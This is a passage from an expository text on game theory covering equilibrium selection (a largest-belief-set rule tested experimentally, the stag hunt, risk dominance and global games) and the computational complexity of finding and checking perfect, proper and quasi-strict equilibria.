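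The intuitive criterion and similar tests can't determine the retailers' beliefs, because the retailers are uncertain about the supplier's actions, not its type. Passive beliefs are the usual assumption in the literature on such contracts. But in some finite games with pure equilibria, passive beliefs support none of them, and the same is true of symmetric beliefs.

Eguia and colleagues propose selecting the outcome supported by the largest set of beliefs. With a high price of 16, the high-price equilibrium survives if a retailer who is offered 7 believes the probability that the other was offered 16 is at most 1/2. The low-price equilibrium survives if a retailer who is offered 16 believes that probability is at most 1/6, so the rule selects the high price. If the high price were 19.8, the 1/6 limit would rise to 0.8 and the rule would select the low price. Treating all beliefs as equally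 likely is also arbitrary, but the rule always selects something in a finite game that has a pure sequential equilibrium.

They tested the rule with 144 participants, who played 50 rounds of a similar game. The supplier's payoffs were the same in two versions of the game, but the retailers' payoffs differed so that the rule predicted the low price in one version and the high price in the other. Passive beliefs and proper equilibrium predicted the low price in both versions, while symmetric beliefs predicted the high price in both.

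In the second half of the experiment, 74% of groups played an equilibrium. The rule predicted the outcome for 94% of these groups, compared with 54% for passive beliefs and 46% for symmetric beliefs. In the last five rounds, suppliers offered the high price 8% of the time in the first version and 92% of the time in the second. Eguia and colleagues don't explain why people behave this way, and they recommend the rule only when there is no good theory of what players believe.

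### The stag hunt

Two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or each can hunt hares alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both strict equilibria, so perfect equilibrium, proper equilibrium and strategic stability rule out neither. Choosing between them is a problem of equilibrium selection.

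(Stag, Stag) is better for both hunters, but Stag is risky because it is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it with probability at least 2/3. Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. Each loses 1 by leaving (Stag, Stag) and 2 by leaving (Hare, Hare). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of losses, which is (Hare, Hare), since 2 × 2 is larger than 1 × 1. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant strategy is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such an opponent, Stag would earn 2 on average and Hare 2.5.

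Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, so their full theory selects (Stag, Stag), though they admitted that their reasons were not compelling. Aumann pointed out that an agreement between the hunters to hunt the stag does not show that either will keep it. A player who intends to hunt hares would also make the agreement, because her payoff rises from 2 to 3 if the other hunts the stag.

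van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance from small doubts about the payoffs. Suppose that Hare earns x if the other player chooses Hare and x + 1 if the other chooses Stag, so that x = 2 gives the game above. The players know that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 4, and each observes it with a small independent error.

1. If x is below 0, Stag is better whatever the other player does. If x is above 3, Hare is.
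2. Let q be the probability that the other player chooses Stag. Stag then earns 4q and Hare earns q + x, so Stag is better if x is below 3q.
3. A player who observes a value near 0 thinks that the other's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower than hers. Players with lower observations choose Stag, so q is at least about 1/2, and Stag is better for her too.
4. Players therefore choose Stag at slightly higher observations as well, and the argument repeats until it reaches x = 3/2, where q = 1/2 makes them indifferent.
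5. The same argument starting from 3 shows that players choose Hare at every observation above 3/2.

At x = 2, both players choose Hare, even if their errors are tiny. The losses from deviating are 3 − x at (Stag, Stag) and x at (Hare, Hare), so risk dominance switches from Stag to Hare at the dividing line, x = 3/2. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that tiny errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games in general.

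The effect of doubts about payoffs depends on the kind of doubt. In the version of the entry game where only the entrant knew about an unusual payoff, doubts brought back an implausible equilibrium. In the stag hunt, doubts select one equilibrium because both players observe x imperfectly and can't rule out chains of reasoning that lead back to values of x where one choice is dominant.

The agreement with risk dominance doesn't extend to larger groups. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several theories in a game where Stag earns 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always earns x. The table shows the value of x below which each theory selects Stag.

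| Number of hunters | Risk dominance | Noisy payoffs | Werner Güth's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Güth's rule compares the products of the losses from deviating alone, so the size of the group doesn't matter. This is hard to believe when one defector can spoil the hunt. With noisy payoffs, the cutoff is 1/n for n hunters, which is also where the equilibrium that maximizes the game's potential changes. In games with more strategies, noise can still give a unique prediction, but *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that the prediction may depend on how the noise is distributed.

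Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the appeal of the safe choice with a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90% sure the stranger will accept, even though you would both gain if you both accepted. They cite the 1990 study by Cooper and colleagues and another from that year by John Van Huyck and colleagues. In both, participants often failed to reach the equilibrium that was best for everyone.

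Payoff dominance and risk dominance can fail to predict play even when they select the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium was both better for everyone and risk-dominant, yet only half of the participants chose the corresponding strategy.

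## How hard is it to compute a refined equilibrium?

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, one task is to find an equilibrium that satisfies a refinement, and another is to check whether a given equilibrium satisfies it. If the equilibrium fails the check, the refinement rules out at least one equilibrium of that game. Checking a Nash equilibrium is easy, because a computer only has to compare each player's payoff with what she would earn from each of her other pure strategies. Finding one is much harder. For perfect and proper equilibrium, checking can be harder than finding.

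Computer scientists classify problems by how hard the worst cases are. Six classes matter here:

- **P:** an algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most as a power of the size of the input.
- **NP:** every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.
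- **∃R:** the question amounts to whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP.
- **PPAD:** find a fixed point of a function that consists of linear pieces.
- **FIXPₐ:** find a point close to a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.
- **PLS:** find a solution that no small change of a specified kind improves.

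A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Problems in the last three classes always have a solution, and the difficulty is in finding it.

*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. With three or more players, finding a point close to a Nash equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete. If a refinement always leaves at least one equilibrium, finding an equilibrium that satisfies it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, because every refined equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

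### Checking a perfect equilibrium

With two players, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither strategy is weakly dominated. To test player 1's strategy s₁, a computer looks for a mixed strategy t that earns at least as much as s₁ against each of player 2's pure strategies and has the largest possible sum of gains over s₁. The constraints and the sum are linear in the probabilities of t, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The strategy s₁ is weakly dominated exactly when the largest sum is positive. In the entry game, the largest sum for the incumbent's plan to fight is 1, so the plan is weakly dominated.

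With three players this test is no longer enough, because perfect equilibrium allows only independent mistakes. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, proved that testing whether a given equilibrium is perfect is then NP-hard. His proof uses the minmax value of a three-player game, which is the lowest payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 if they randomize independently and she plays a best response.

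Suppose, for example, that players 2 and 3 each choose a or b. Player 1 chooses U, which earns her 1 unless both others choose a, or D, which earns her 1 unless both choose b. Otherwise she gets 0. If players 2 and 3 each toss a coin, U and D both earn 3/4, and no other independent choices hold her to less. The minmax value is therefore 3/4. Miltersen's construction turns this into a question about perfection:

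1. Give every player an extra strategy, Quit. If anyone quits, player 1 gets r. If nobody quits, she gets the same as before. Players 2 and 3 always get 0.
2. Everyone quitting is a Nash equilibrium, since one player who changes her mind affects nothing.
3. Let r = 0.8. Suppose players 2 and 3 each slip with probability ε, and toss a coin between a and b when they do. If player 1 doesn't quit, she gets 3/4 when both slip and 0.8 otherwise, an average of 0.8 − 0.05ε². Quitting is better, so the equilibrium is perfect.
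4. Let r = 0.7. However players 2 and 3 slip, U or D earns player 1 at least 3/4 when both do. She should not quit, so the equilibrium is not perfect.

Everyone quitting is therefore perfect if r is above the minmax value but not if r is below it. A polynomial-time test for perfection could then be used to decide whether the minmax value is above or below r, a problem Christian Borgs and colleagues had shown to be NP-hard.

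The difficulty comes from requiring mistakes to be independent. If players 2 and 3 could coordinate their mistakes, using a shared coin to choose between (a, a) and (b, b), they would hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2, and the equilibrium would survive at r = 0.7. Finding the best coordinated mistakes only requires solving a linear program.

Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements*, proved the same hardness for checking proper, sequential and quasi-perfect equilibria and curb sets. They also showed that checking perfection is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Hansen (2017), in *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements*, then proved that all these checks are ∃R-complete with three or more players.

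### Checking a proper equilibrium

*Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given pure equilibrium of a two-player game is proper. Polynomial-time tests do exist for perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium in two-player games.

The proof starts from a logical formula and builds a game in which each player has a strategy g that gives both players 1 whatever the other does. Against g, every strategy earns 1, so the ranking of a player's mistakes depends only on the other player's mistakes. The most likely mistakes must therefore be best responses to each other and so form an equilibrium of the rest of the game. In one of these equilibria both players choose a strategy f and get 2 each, but if f were their most likely mistake, f would be better than g and (g, g) would not be proper. Every other equilibrium of the rest of the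 game corresponds to a way of making the formula true. So (g, g) is proper exactly when the formula can be true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is a standard NP-complete problem.

Checking becomes easy if whoever finds the equilibrium also supplies the mistakes that justify it. *Computing a Proper Equilibrium of a Bimatrix Game* (Sørensen, 2012) gives an algorithm that returns each probability as a formula in ε, and the resulting profile is ε-proper for every sufficiently small ε. A computer can verify these formulas in polynomial time.

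### What finding one costs

Finding a perfect or proper equilibrium of a normal-form game is no harder in the worst case than finding a Nash equilibrium. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) shows this for perfect equilibrium, and *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium* shows it for proper equilibrium in games with three or more players.

| | Find, two players | Find, three or more | Check, two players | Check, three or more |
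|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete | In P | In P |
| Perfect | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete | In P | ∃R-complete |
| Proper | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete | NP-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Quasi-strict | PPAD-complete | May not exist | In P | In P |

The last row is partly new. Norde's theorem guarantees that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but it was unclear how hard it is to find one. The set of these equilibria need not be closed. In the entry game, for example, it lacks the endpoints of the stay-out segment. The fixed points of a continuous function form a closed set, so they can't always be exactly the quasi-strict equilibria. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) instead constructs a function whose fixed points can each be converted into a quasi-strict equilibrium, which places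 the two-player problem in PPAD. It also proves that with three or more players, deciding whether a quasi-strict equilibrium exists is ∃R-complete, even in zero-sum games. Checking a candidate is trivial, whereas for perfect equilibrium existence is guaranteed and checking is hard.

In two-player games, finding a test-set equilibrium (Milgrom and Mollner's refinement) is also no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because every proper equilibrium of such a game is a test-set equilibrium.

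Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. Miltersen and Sørensen showed in 2006 how to find a proper equilibrium by solving a number of linear programs proportional to the number of pure strategies. For zero-sum game trees, *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* gives a polynomial-time method that is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, which did not scale beyond toy examples.

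### Solving a game with symbolic mistakes

Solving the perturbed game with a tiny ε can give a solution far from every Nash equilibrium of the original game. Anagnostides and colleagues construct potential games where this happens. One has 41 players with two strategies each. Even when the players make mistakes with probability 2^(−1024), which is less than 10^(−308), the perturbed game has an equilibrium that differs from every Nash equilibrium of the original game by 1/2 in at least one probability.

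Their algorithm for pure equilibria of potential games instead treats ε as a symbol, so payoffs are polynomials in ε. To compare two payoffs for all sufficiently small ε, we compare their constant terms first, then the coefficients of ε if those tie, and so on. The players take turns switching to a best response until no player can gain by switching.

Myerson's three-by-three game is a potential game, because both players always get the same payoff. Suppose play starts at the equilibrium (B, R) and each player makes each of the two possible mistakes with probability ε.

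| Current profile | Player to move | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, R) | Row | T: −9 + 19ε, M: −7 + 14ε, B: −7 − 2ε | Switch to M |
| (M, R) | Column | L: −8ε, C: −7ε, R: −7 − 2ε | Switch to C |
| (M, C) | Row | T: −8ε, M: −7ε, B: −7 − 2ε | Stay |

By symmetry, the column player also stays, so the process ends at the perfect equilibrium (M, C). Without mistakes, the process would have remained at (B, R).

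To find a proper equilibrium, each player instead ranks her strategies from best to worst and plays them with probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε². The process starts at (M, C), with R as the column player's likelier mistake. Leaving out a common factor, the row player gets −9ε + ε² from T, −7ε from M and about −7 from B, so she stays with M, but T is now her likelier mistake. The column player then gets ε − 9ε² from L and −7ε² from C, so she switches to L. The row player's best response to L is T, and the process ends at (T, L), the game's only proper equilibrium.

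Each switch raises the potential of the perturbed game, and there are finitely many profiles, so the process always ends, though it may take a long time.

### Potential games

If the payoff table of a potential game is written out in full, we can find a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time by calculating the potential of every cell with symbolic mistakes and choosing the cell with the highest. This method doesn't determine whether any other equilibrium is perfect. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that checking whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard, even in three-player games where everyone gets the same payoff.

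With many players the full table is too large to write out, and the input is a formula for the potential. Finding a pure Nash equilibrium is then PLS-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the refinements cost the same:

- Finding a pure perfect or pure proper equilibrium is PLS-complete.
- In game trees, so is finding a pure extensive-form perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- If travellers with the same start and destination choose routes through a network where delays depend on traffic, finding a perfect equilibrium takes polynomial time, as it does for Nash equilibrium.
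- If a potential game consists of two-player games between pairs of players, finding a mixed perfect or proper equilibrium is in both PPAD and PLS.

These results compare how hard the problems are, but a particular method can still be much slower for one concept than for the other. In one class of games, a group of three players votes on each of several yes-or-no questions, with a small penalty if too many groups are split. Once a group is unanimous, no single vote changes its answer, so players who ignore the possibility of mistakes soon stop switching votes. If players allow for others' mistakes, any vote could be decisive, so they keep switching to improve the answers, which can take exponentially many steps.

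In another class of games, mistakes can shorten the process instead. Two extra players can secure a large reward for everyone, but only if both choose the same special option. Neither gains by choosing it alone, so without mistakes the other players may go through an exponentially long series of improvements. With mistakes, both extra players switch almost at once and the process soon ends.

### Proper equilibrium in game trees

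A game tree's payoff table can be exponentially larger than the tree, so results about payoff tables don't automatically apply to trees. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) showed that refinements defined on the tree are no harder to compute than Nash equilibrium when there are three or more players. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, proved the same for a stricter version of quasi-perfect equilibrium, with any number of players.

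Proper equilibrium of the normal form is stricter still. Suppose player 2 wins $1 from player 1 by guessing whether she chose heads or tails, and player 1 can add a gift of $1. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 never gives the gift and player 2 would always guess heads after receiving one. Quasi-perfection allows this because player 1 might be equally likely to give the gift by mistake after either choice. But if player 2 guesses heads, a gift with tails costs player 1 $1 and a gift with heads costs her $2. Properness makes the gift with tails the more likely mistake, so player 2 should guess tails instead. In the only proper equilibrium, player 2 guesses heads or tails with equal probability.

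For two decades, nobody knew how hard it was to find a proper equilibrium in a game tree. Properness requires ranking all of a player's plans, and a player with a yes-or-no choice in each of 40 situations has 2^40 plans, about a trillion. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that ranking the 40 choices is enough. If only one of the situations will arise, the player can make the wrong choice that loses the least with probability ε, the next with probability ε², and so on. Some distribution over the trillion plans has these error rates and satisfies properness. The payoffs depend only on the error rates, so nobody has to write the distribution down.

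In a general tree, the method ranks each move by the best payoff that any plan containing it can earn. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXPₐ-complete with three or more, the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Where a refinement costs more

The method fails for polytope games, in which each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities and the region's corners are the pure strategies. Game trees are a special case. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium of a polytope game is NP-hard even with two players who always get the same payoff. They describe this as the first natural class of games in which a refined equilibrium is harder to find than a Nash equilibrium.

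Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-complete.

1. Player 1 gives each number a plus or minus sign, and her payoff is roughly the resulting total. The inequalities keep this total from exceeding 1. She can also take a special option that earns −1/2.
2. Her best plans have a total of 1. An equal split has a total of 0, so it ranks above the special option. Every other plan earns about −1 or less.
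3. In a proper equilibrium, her likeliest mistake is therefore an equal split if one exists, and the special option if none does.
4. A small extra term in the payoff makes player 2 prefer one action if equal splits are the likelier mistake and the other action if the special option is.

Player 2's action in any proper equilibrium therefore reveals whether the numbers split equally. Perfect equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rank mistakes. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a perfect equilibrium is in PLS for potential games of this type, including the one in the proof. No problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.
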